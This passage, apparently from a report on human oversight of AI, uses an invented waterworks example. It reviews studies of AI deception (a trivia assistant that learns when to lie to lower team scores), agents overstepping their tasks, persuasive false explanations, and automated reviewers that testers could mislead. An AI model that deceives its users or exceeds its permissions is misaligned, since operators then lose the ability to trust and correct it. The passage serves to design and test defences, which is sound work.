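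These results follow from the formula, and Fan and colleagues did not test it on people. The results also depend heavily on some of their modelling choices. Their algebra assumes that recent experience dominates, so one error is enough to destroy reliance, but their simulation gives past experience four-fifths of the weight. In one part of the simulation, a task without an attack counts as 0.7, exactly the threshold. If nothing else affects reliance, a person who has dropped below 0.7 can then approach it but never reach it, however well the AI performs. Real operators presumably do forgive errors, and they may also be less accurate than their AI, whereas the main simulation assumes they are more accurate.

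*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) takes a more empirical approach, treating trust as a hidden state inferred from what people do. Its model predicted real participants' reliance on AI better than several alternatives. A plant that wants to forecast its operators' behaviour should start from data of this kind. The formula is more useful for exploring what would happen after an error.

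Fan and colleagues also counted how many security papers consider people. They took a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), filtered it by keyword and similarity of meaning, and read the papers that remained. Only nine, about 0.1% of the original list, dealt with human questions in any depth. The filter may have missed some, and the list is not meant to cover human factors journals, where much of the relevant work appears. Even so, an engineer who reads only the literature on attacks will learn very little about operators.

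### Experiments on attacked teams

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks that lower trust. The researchers asked 225 people online to name the bird species in photographs with help from an AI that was normally 96% accurate. Each person answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the AI got them wrong. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others they chose birds that most people find easy.

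Participants then saw ten photographs without any attack, and the AI was right about all of them. People who had seen it fail on easy birds followed it less than people who had seen it fail on random ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2% of the variation in reliance. How far the AI's earlier wrong answers were from the truth made no clear difference. Every group saw attacks, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the attacks lowered reliance overall.

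People seem to judge an AI by the cases where they already know the answer. If the adviser suddenly proposes absurd doses on a calm day, the operators will probably stop using it. The works should consider that somebody may want them to stop.

The best-known experiments on human-AI crews used a simulated drone with a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) describes three of them. In the third, 20 pairs of students flew ten 40-minute missions with a pilot they believed was an AI but who was actually a trained experimenter. Equipment failed on some missions, and on others the pilot misunderstood the crew. During a simulated cyberattack near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew towards a known threat while claiming to be doing something else.

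The crews coped worse with the attack than with the other failures. With practice they overcame more equipment failures but fewer failures of the pilot. The comparison is partly unfair to the crews, because the attack came only once, on the busiest mission, so they could not practise handling it. The paper also contrasts two crews. Members of the one that performed well messaged each other more during every failure and overcame the attack. In the other, the photographer may not have noticed it. A related study, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), found that low-performing crews trusted the supposed AI less, though their poor results may have caused the distrust.

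These pilots had a limited vocabulary and belong to an earlier generation of AI. Newer experiments use a real program that lies. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the team divided points among its members and the AI according to whose answer it trusted. It scored the points it had given to those who were right. For the first ten rounds the AI was honest and 75% accurate. For the remaining 15 it chose when to lie, using a model that predicted how the team's trust would change.

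The teams' scores fell significantly with the version that learned that model from data on earlier players. With the other version, which used a simpler psychological model, the fall could have been due to chance. The teams learned to distrust the AI only after it had made them lose points, and they did not learn which of their human colleagues was most reliable. Musaffar and colleagues compared each team with its own earlier rounds and had no teams whose AI stayed honest throughout, so tiredness may explain part of the fall, though it can't easily explain why one version did more harm than the other.

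The teams also learned the right answer after every round, whereas an operator at the waterworks who accepts a bad dose may get no such correction for hours. Musaffar and colleagues then gave several language models the same histories and asked them to divide the points in place of the people, and the lying AI lowered the models' scores too. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

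Asking more people for their opinion gives less protection if they have all seen the same false advice. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI's error can bias every voter in the same direction. They propose a brain-computer interface as a safeguard for drone teams, but few waterworks will want to fit their operators with one. Asking a second operator who has not seen the AI's advice is a cheaper way to get an independent opinion.

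### Explanations and displayed confidence

Developers often offer explanations to help people catch an AI's mistakes. Fan, Zhang and Yuan, who built the reliance formula, later tested what happens when the explanation is hostile. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), they gave 205 people 40 questions each. Every question came with an answer and a language model's explanation of it, which was correct for ten questions and persuasive but wrong for the other 30. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based their rating on.

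| Basis of the rating | Average trust, correct answers | Average trust, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The person's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Those who drew on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On easy questions, trust was well below normal when the answer was wrong (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The most convincing explanations sounded like an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics, while flattery generally worked less well.

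This is a problem for the waterworks because "The sensor has read 0.4 too low since its last service" is short, neutral and technical, as a good explanation from the adviser should be.

The experiment is limited evidence against explanations. Every answer came with one, so it doesn't show that people would do better without them. It also measured ratings rather than decisions with consequences, and the participants were not professionals. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to about 2.0 after ten in a row. But they counted a low rating as a detection, so the long runs would come from people who are suspicious of everything and whose next rating would be low anyway. A separate analysis found that one task had almost no effect on trust in the next. This is hard to reconcile with a formula that gives the past a weight of 0.8, although participants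 apparently did not learn which answers were right, so they had little experience to carry forward.

Other evidence supports using explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that explanations matched to the user's current trust reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. Slowing the interaction down reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Adapting to users' trust could help against honest mistakes. But if an attacker writes the explanations, a system that detects a user's doubt could do harm by making them more persuasive at that moment.

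An explanation is safer when the operator can check it. Fan and colleagues propose that software should look up each figure and citation and mark it as verified or not, though they have not tested this. The adviser's reason could then read "correction of 0.4 from a contractor's note, not confirmed by a calibration record", and the operator would know to ask for that record.

Displayed confidence is a simpler aid. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that showing an AI's confidence helped people match their trust to its accuracy, but did not by itself improve their decisions. For that, people also needed some knowledge that the AI lacked. For security, a further problem is that the adviser calculates its confidence from the same inputs as the dose. If it accepts the false note, it may report high confidence that the water contains 1.0. An attacker who controls the display can show any figure.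 Displayed confidence can warn an operator that a storm has produced unfamiliar readings, but a high figure should never be a reason to skip a hand test.

### Independent readings and the operator's own answer

A hand test of the chlorine gives the operator knowledge that doesn't depend on the adviser. In the explanation experiment, people's own knowledge did more than anything else to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is indirect evidence for such tests. Research by Dzindolet and colleagues suggests that the works could also post a running comparison of the adviser's estimates with the hand tests, so operators can see whether the adviser has been accurate enough to trust that week. The same record would help restore confidence after an attack meant to discredit a sound adviser.

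Hand tests have errors too, and a test every two hours gives little evidence about the proposals made in between. The comparison also depends on an accurate record, so an attacker with access to the test log could alter it to make the adviser look more or less reliable than it is. The person who does the test should therefore write the result on paper before typing it in.

The works could test the adviser in daily use, as well as trialling new updates, by occasionally giving it saved readings for which engineers already know the right dose. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated this idea for a surveillance team of robots, an AI and a human analyst, using "bait tasks" to reveal which member an attacker had compromised. The abstract reports about 80% mission success under heavy attack, but the introduction gives 60%, and no real people took part. The basic check still takes little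 effort, though like the trials, it could miss a backdoor.

Operators could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. At the waterworks, an operator who saw a reading of 0.6 and a target of 0.8 would write down a higher dose. The AI adviser, misled by the note, would then propose a lower one. Opposite answers are hard to overlook, and the rule could require a hand test whenever they occur. The comparison would not reveal a falsified sensor reading, because it would mislead both the operator and the AI.

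The most direct evidence comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who tested several designs on 199 people. Designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking.

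Participants in both the bird and the trivia experiments answered first, and the attacks still affected them. Answering first might even make an attack on trust more effective, because people who have just committed to an answer will notice when the AI contradicts it. Nobody will write down 96 careful doses a day, so the works could ask for the operator's own dose a few times a shift, at times that outsiders can't predict, and whenever the adviser recommends a large change.

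### Impersonated colleagues and suppliers

The operator also depends on people whom an attacker can impersonate. Huang and Zhu describe how impostors exploit people's tendency to obey authority, favour their own group and hurry when something seems scarce or urgent. People also like to be consistent, so an impostor may begin with a harmless request. Someone posing as the water laboratory might ask on Monday for the latest chlorine reading, and on Tuesday ask the operator to lower the dose.

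Until recently, a familiar voice was reasonable evidence of who was calling. Software can now clone a voice from a short recording, and video can be faked too. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Later that year, a Ferrari executive grew suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had just recommended, and the caller hung up.

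That question was clever, but a works shouldn't depend on anyone being clever at the end of a night shift. A call-back rule asks less of the operator:

1. End the call without changing the dose.
2. Ring the laboratory on the number printed on the list at the desk, never on one that the caller gives.
3. Ask the person on duty to confirm the result and its sample number.
4. Write down who confirmed it, then change the dose.

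The physical limits make this practical because the tank responds slowly enough that a five-minute call will rarely matter. The rule also helps when operators trust too little. After one false call, they may start to doubt real warnings from the laboratory, and a quick confirmation lets them act on a real one without guessing.

The same rule should cover the supplier. If someone claiming to be the supplier calls about an urgent update or asks for remote access, the operator should hang up and call the supplier on the number in the contract. The rule has to apply to managers too, because impostors could pose as managers if they were exempt. Managers should thank operators who hang up on them to verify the call.

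No controlled trial seems to have tested call-back rules, so the case for them rests on how the attack works. Someone who can edit the list of phone numbers can defeat the check, so the works should keep the list on paper and allow only two people, acting together, to change it. The phones may also fail, which is another reason to practise the drill without them. A call-back confirms only who is speaking, so a laboratory technician with a grudge would pass, and only another test of the water would expose a false result.

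### What to expect from training

Many organisations respond to these threats by training their staff to spot them. In the largest recent test of this, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), researchers randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system, to different kinds of training or to none. Over eight months, they sent these employees ten simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages that try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

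One reason is that most people barely looked at the training page that appeared after they clicked. Those who finished an interactive version were about 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Suppose 15% of the 40 people at the waterworks would click on a convincing email, and training reduces that to 13.3%. The expected number of clicks falls from 6 to 5.3. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is above 99% either way, and one click may be enough for the attacker. The works will gain more from ensuring that a stolen office password can't give access to the dosing equipment.

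The hospital study measured clicks on emails, so it provides little evidence about telephone calls or decisions on a dose. The results from the drone crews suggest that the content of training matters. In a later experiment with 30 crews, Johnson and colleagues gave some crews training that stressed the supposed AI's shortcomings. Their trust in it held up better over time, but they performed no better than crews with ordinary training. Other crews trained with a pilot that demonstrated good teamwork, without lecturing, by sharing and requesting information early. These crews photographed targets faster and overcame more AI failures.

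Training can therefore be expected to teach people what to do, more than to make them permanently suspicious. The waterworks could have a colleague ring the control room once a month, pose as the laboratory, and see whether the operator calls back. It could also measure how quickly the first person reports a suspicious email, because even if five people click, one early report gives the waterworks a chance to change their passwords before an attacker uses them. Huang and Zhu cite evidence that people are more likely to fall for phishing when it is rare, which favors short, frequent practice over a long annual course.

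## Designing alarms and approvals that people can check

Call-backs, hand tests, written doses and the adviser's 96 proposals a day all take up an operator's attention. Nobody can examine everything carefully for a whole shift, so the designers of alarms and approval prompts have to choose what deserves the operator's attention and provide enough evidence to judge it.

### How attention fails

Watching for something that rarely happens is tiring, and people get worse at it quickly. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment prompted by the problems of wartime radar operators. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial one step a second, and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. This happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour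 after that.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied it in a three-week field experiment with people who saw permission warnings when installing phone apps. Participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In a companion brain-imaging experiment, attention to warnings fell over a working week but partly recovered between days, so a break from warnings also helps.

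People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of this effect disappeared if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses are hasty responses. Later work found that the effect persisted for some kinds of target, so an "undo" button is worth having but won't prevent every miss.

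Automation makes these weaknesses matter more. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, mainly watching for trouble and taking over when it comes. People are bad at watching, as Mackworth's participants showed, and when a machine does the daily work, they lose the skills they need to take over. An operator at the waterworks might accept the machine's routine doses for months, then have to set doses by hand during the worst storm of the year.

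Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires, because reviewers face too many prompts and get too little practice at the underlying work. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, the next system could learn from tired users' approvals to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and they present the loop as a risk but don't measure it.

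Some of the best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the fall.

### Rare harm and long queues

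Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer blocks 66% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. These figures and all the waterworks figures in this section are invented. The table shows what happens to 100,000 requests.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 66 | 9,990 | 10,056 |
| Approved | 34 | 89,910 | 89,944 |
| All requests | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

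Only 66 of the 10,056 blocks are correct, or about 1 in 152. If 34% of the requests were harmful, 77% of the same reviewer's blocks would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct at the original rate of harmful requests, the reviewer could block no more than about 1 in 1,500 harmless requests.

The reviewer has still stopped two-thirds of the harmful requests, but has made about 151 needless blocks for each harmful request stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a needless block is. At the waterworks, it usually delays a small change in dose by fifteen minutes, which matters little. In an office, it might hold up somebody's work, and colleagues will soon complain about a reviewer whose blocks are nearly always wrong, which the reviewer can stop by approving more requests.

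The number of requests also matters. Reviewing 200 requests a shift at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, more than a fifth of an eight-hour shift. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would see one about every five shifts. The adviser makes only 32 proposals a shift, which take 16 minutes to check at the same pace. The difficulty is that checking them is monotonous, because nearly every proposal is fine.

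### How people review an AI agent's requests

Many AI agents pause before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports results from a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed 12% of blatantly destructive commands, but 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, for example by reading stored passwords.

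Players also blocked many harmless commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. 65% approved the command that players missed most often, even though a log just above the prompt showed what it would do, so displaying the evidence evidently doesn't ensure that people will read it.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. Real threats are much rarer, so real reviewers may miss a larger share. But developers at work aren't timed, and they know the project.

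A controlled study with rarer threats produced a much worse result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. One approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, a separate AI model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

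The drop from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, though it could reflect tiredness or a difference between the people who saw the command early and those who saw it late. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study when it made automated review the default in its product. But the direction fits the older experiments, and even a large correction for these problems would leave human reviewers well behind automated review.

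Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is limited evidence of carelessness, because if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The 39% rejection rate for plans Claude presents is more informative. It suggests that people do push back when they see a whole piece of work, though many of those rejections probably concern taste or direction rather than danger.

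*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review.

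### Is approval a safeguard?

Some security practitioners have concluded that human approval shouldn't count as a safeguard. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* says it is a "dangerous fallacy" to treat human review as the ultimate safeguard when an agent processes thousands of data points a second. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the same concern about companies that will soon run thousands of agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

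The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an AI agent proposed during cyber testing in 2026, but warns that in several cases safety depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Both sides can be right because human approval works much better in some settings than in others. People blocked about 14% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and 66% of the threats in the game. With the best prompt in an experiment described below, they blocked 76% of harmful requests. The tasks and participants differ too much to compare these rates directly, but a company that says "a person approves every action" has told its customers very little about how well they are protected.

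Automated reviewers also make mistakes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic advises against using the reviewer in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would include a waterworks.

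IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) reports a middle position from security leaders at the Black Hat security conference in August. They recommended automating defensive tasks that are frequent and reversible, while keeping human approval for high-risk actions. This position seems to fit the evidence best. But where a missed request could cause a serious loss, a safeguard other than approval, such as an interlock, still has to limit the damage.

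### Which decisions need a person

A useful test from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) is to identify the most serious thing an agent can finish before somebody else has to make an independent decision. This can be worse than any single permission suggests. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract.

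Suppose the waterworks buys an agent for its office, to schedule repairs, order supplies and sort contractors' notes. It might divide the agent's work as follows.

| Action | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft next week's repair schedule | A fixed rule allows it | Staff can change the draft |
| Reorder the usual amount of chlorine from the usual supplier | A fixed rule, with a monthly limit | A computer can check the amount and the supplier |
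| Pass a sensor correction to the adviser | A technician at the sensor | Only a measurement shows whether the correction is true |
| Sign a contract with a new supplier | A manager | The commitment is hard to reverse |
| Change the pump, an interlock or the alarm log | Nobody, because the agent has no connection to them | No office task requires it |

For the last row, the works should remove the connection instead of adding a prompt that staff must always refuse. Anthropic's product has a weaker version of this, a set of "hard denies" that its automated reviewer is designed never to approve. A user who still wants such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

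Standing rules help only if they decide whether an action is allowed, rather than leaving that decision to the user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. Those who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 20 percentage points less. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far.

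These actions included adding $12 of travel insurance, which some participants may have wanted, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. The "ask" rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing rules. Those who write the works' rules should choose "allow" or "never" wherever they can, and keep "ask" for decisions that depend on facts a rule can't capture.

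Most actions may not need an approval prompt. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) covers a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can't affect anything else. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, and checking them at 30 seconds each would have taken six hours. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials, and the other three went to a person. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers were able to mislead the reviewer and that it doesn't guarantee security.

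Asking less often can even be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the busier guard can have the worse outcome because the reviewer tires. The reasoning fits in one line:

share of harm caught = share of harmful requests sent to the reviewer × share of those that the reviewer blocks

Suppose a reviewer who sees all 200 requests in a shift blocks 20% of the harmful ones, but would block 60% if there were only 20 to check. If an automatic sorter passes on the 20 requests it rates riskiest, and these include 80% of the harmful ones, the reviewer blocks 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of all harmful requests instead of 20%. But if the sorter finds only 30% of the harmful requests, the total falls to 18%, slightly worse than sending everything. So before a company cuts the number of requests its reviewers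 see, it needs to know how well its sorter works against someone trying to fool it.

### What the prompt should show

An approval prompt usually describes only the next step. A request to send a file to an approved auditor looks harmless unless the reviewer can also see that the file contains data the user said must stay inside the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. The last column of the table below is the median time multiplied by 200, so it is only a rough guide to the load.

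| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Time for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 54 minutes |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 78 minutes |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 129 minutes |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 111 minutes |

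Most of the improvement came from adding information. Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that the last step, from the log to the statement of the consequence, made no difference to unsafe approvals. Half the requests in the study were harmful, so all the error rates might be worse in daily use. The table still suggests that the fullest prompt is worth the extra time. Checking 100 requests with it takes about 55 minutes, as long as checking 200 with a short description, but reviewers approve fewer than half as many of the harmful requests they see.

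The facts in the prompt also need to come from somewhere other than the agent requesting approval. Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor that recorded the agent's actions without using the agent's account of them. Anthropic's automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but none of the agent's explanations. When Anthropic's engineers included those explanations and the results from the agent's tools, the reviewer performed worse. An independent record can still be incomplete. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of the violations, and a reviewer who relied on it would have had no warning of the rest.

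At the waterworks, a prompt to accept a lower dose should therefore show the latest hand test and the sensor's last calibration above the adviser's reason. If nobody has calibrated the sensor since the contractor filed the note, the prompt should show that too. It should also show whether the operator can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It also suggests separate buttons for refusing one action and refusing the whole approach, so that an agent doesn't return with a slightly different version of what the user rejected.

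### Alarms

An alarm should show an operator that something is wrong, what to do about it and how long they have to act. If there is nothing to do, the message belongs in a log. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, suggests that an operator can usually handle about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. An attacker could create such a flood deliberately, which was the aim of one of the Red team's attacks in the drone wargame.

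If chlorine stops entering the tank at the waterworks, an alarm at 0.7 milligrams per litre gives the operator about 55 minutes before the standby pump starts at 0.6, and two hours before the water reaches the lower limit of 0.5 (both calculated with the earlier formula for the tank). An alarm at 0.78, just below the target, would give more warning, but it would go off with every small fluctuation, and the operators would learn to silence it.

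An alarm message might read: "Chlorine at the tank outlet is 0.7 and falling. Test by hand now. If the test agrees, raise the dose." The hand test comes first in case the sensor is wrong. If one broken flow meter triggers ten alarms, the system should show one alarm that names the meter and list the others underneath.

### Batches and second reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues suggest batching, in which an agent completes a sensible unit of work and a person reviews all of it together. Similarly, a waterworks operator can check one dose carefully, with a hand test, and leave it in place for four hours. During that time, the display prompts the operator only if the adviser proposes a dose outside a narrow range around the checked one. Instead of glancing at 32 proposals in a shift, the operator does two proper checks and reviews any proposals outside the range. The contractor's false correction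 of 0.4 would have produced a large change, so the operator would have seen it.

A harmful action can slip through when staff approve it in a batch with harmless ones. Each batch should contain only reversible actions of the same kind, and the system should pull out anything unusual for separate review. A slow drift could still stay within the range, so staff need to do a separate hand test for each four-hour period.

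A second reviewer helps if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each blocks 66% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and either can block a request. If they judge independently, together they miss 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%, of the harmful requests. They also block 19% of the harmless ones, so a smaller share of their blocks is correct than with one reviewer. If the second person just trusts the first, they still miss 34% of the harmful requests, and the works pays for a second reviewer without any benefit.

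Two-person approval of sensor corrections has the same weakness. The works can strengthen it by having the second person, a technician, measure the sensor against a reference sample and enter the result before seeing the figure in the note. The system then compares the two figures. A technician who skipped the measurement would have to make up a result.

Adding a person after a good automated check may achieve little if the person has to look at everything. In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 943. A person adds more when they know something the software doesn't, such as that no contractor was due at the works that day.

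### Keeping reviewers in practice

Planted test requests can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed tests as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. Tests also make targets more common. At 200 requests a shift, two planted ones would raise the rate of targets from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep reporting targets when they became rare again.

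The software must discard a planted request whatever the reviewer answers, so that approving one by mistake does no damage. An operator would see 40 planted requests over 20 shifts, which is enough to distinguish someone who catches 90% from someone who catches half, but too few to distinguish 80% from 70%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse it to judge performance. The works should use the results to change schedules and prompts, not to set pay. It also should not count needless blocks against anyone, since even a useful reviewer will make many.

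Reviewers also need to practise the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their tasks without AI. At the waterworks, each operator could repeat the drill without the adviser on one shift in ten. Because most of those shifts will be calm, the works should also replay readings from past storms on a training screen, where operators can choose doses and see how those doses would have affected the water.

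## Testing people, AI and safeguards together

The training screen that replays past storms can also replay attacks. The waterworks can seat an operator at it, connect a copy of the AI adviser and a spare interlock, and give all three the same false reading. The exercise shows whether the town's water would have stayed safe, which can't be learned by testing the operator, the adviser and the interlock separately.

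### Setting up an exercise

The scenarios come from the control map. In one of them, an intruder makes the main chlorine sensor read 1.0 milligrams per litre while the real level is falling. (All the waterworks figures in this section are invented.) Engineers load the readings from a recorded shift, and a software model of the tank calculates the true chlorine level from the dose the operator sets. The testers may change only what the intruder could reach. The operator has the usual screen, phone and test kit, and a hand test gives the true level but takes as long as a real one would.

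Some of the equipment in a test can be real. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers replaced a cooling-water temperature of about 14.8°C in a nuclear plant simulator with a false 200°C. A physical controller read the false value and passed it to a virtual copy of the plant, which showed bright red around the sensor. A reading of 200°C is obviously wrong, so an exercise for operators needs a more plausible false value. The room can be realistic too. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a study of how experienced grid operators use a machine's advice, in a replica control room with 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. For its test, the waterworks needs only a desk and copies of its two displays.

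Testers should record whether a loss occurred, how long the operator took to suspect a problem, and how long it then took to restore a safe dose. Suppose bad advice leads two crews to dose at 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the concentration in the tank falls to the lower limit of 0.5 in 8.3 hours. One crew suspects a problem after an hour, then spends eight hours arguing with the supplier about whose fault it is. The other notices nothing for five hours but restores the dose within one more. Only the second crew keeps the water safe, because it restores the dose before the concentration reaches the limit. This is why Thapa and colleagues include the time from detection to containment among their criteria for judging such systems.

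Some runs should contain no attack, because an operator who rejects every proposal would otherwise get a perfect score. In the other runs, the attack should often come late. Fan and colleagues argue that people check less after a series of accurate answers, so a test of a single decision can miss the moment when they are easiest to fool. Testers can also run the same attack on a quiet shift and on one with frequent phone calls. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends testing human oversight as a security control instead of assuming that it works, and lists workload, time pressure and independent evidence among the factors that determine its strength.

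### Why multiplying separate rates misleads

Suppose tests of the model show that attacks mislead the adviser 30% of the time. In a separate study, operators accept 40% of its bad proposals. Inspection records show that the low-chlorine interlock fails on 5% of the occasions when it should act. Multiplying the three gives the share of attacks that cause a loss:

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.006, or 0.6%

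Suppose the interlock's own sensor broke, and a technician wired the interlock to the main sensor as a temporary fix. The intruder's false reading of 1.0 now reaches the adviser, the operator's screen and the interlock. The adviser proposes a lower dose, and the operator accepts 90% of the time because the screen also shows 1.0. The interlock never starts the standby pump, because the reading it receives indicates plenty of chlorine.

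| Attack | AI misled | Operator accepts | Interlock fails | Attacks causing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part fails for its own reasons | 30% | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| False sensor feeds the AI and the screen | 30% | 90% | 5% | 1.35% |
| False sensor feeds the interlock as well | 30% | 90% | 100% | **27%** |

The loss rate is 45 times higher in the last row than in the first. Operators' greater willingness to accept advice accounts for a factor of 2.25, and the interlock for a factor of 20. Giving the interlock its own sensor again would therefore reduce the loss rate far more than retraining the operators. Keeping the adviser's rate at 30% is optimistic, since a false chlorine reading would probably mislead it more often.

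There is nothing wrong with multiplication itself. The correct formula is

chance of a loss = chance that the AI is misled × chance that the operator then accepts × chance that the interlock then fails

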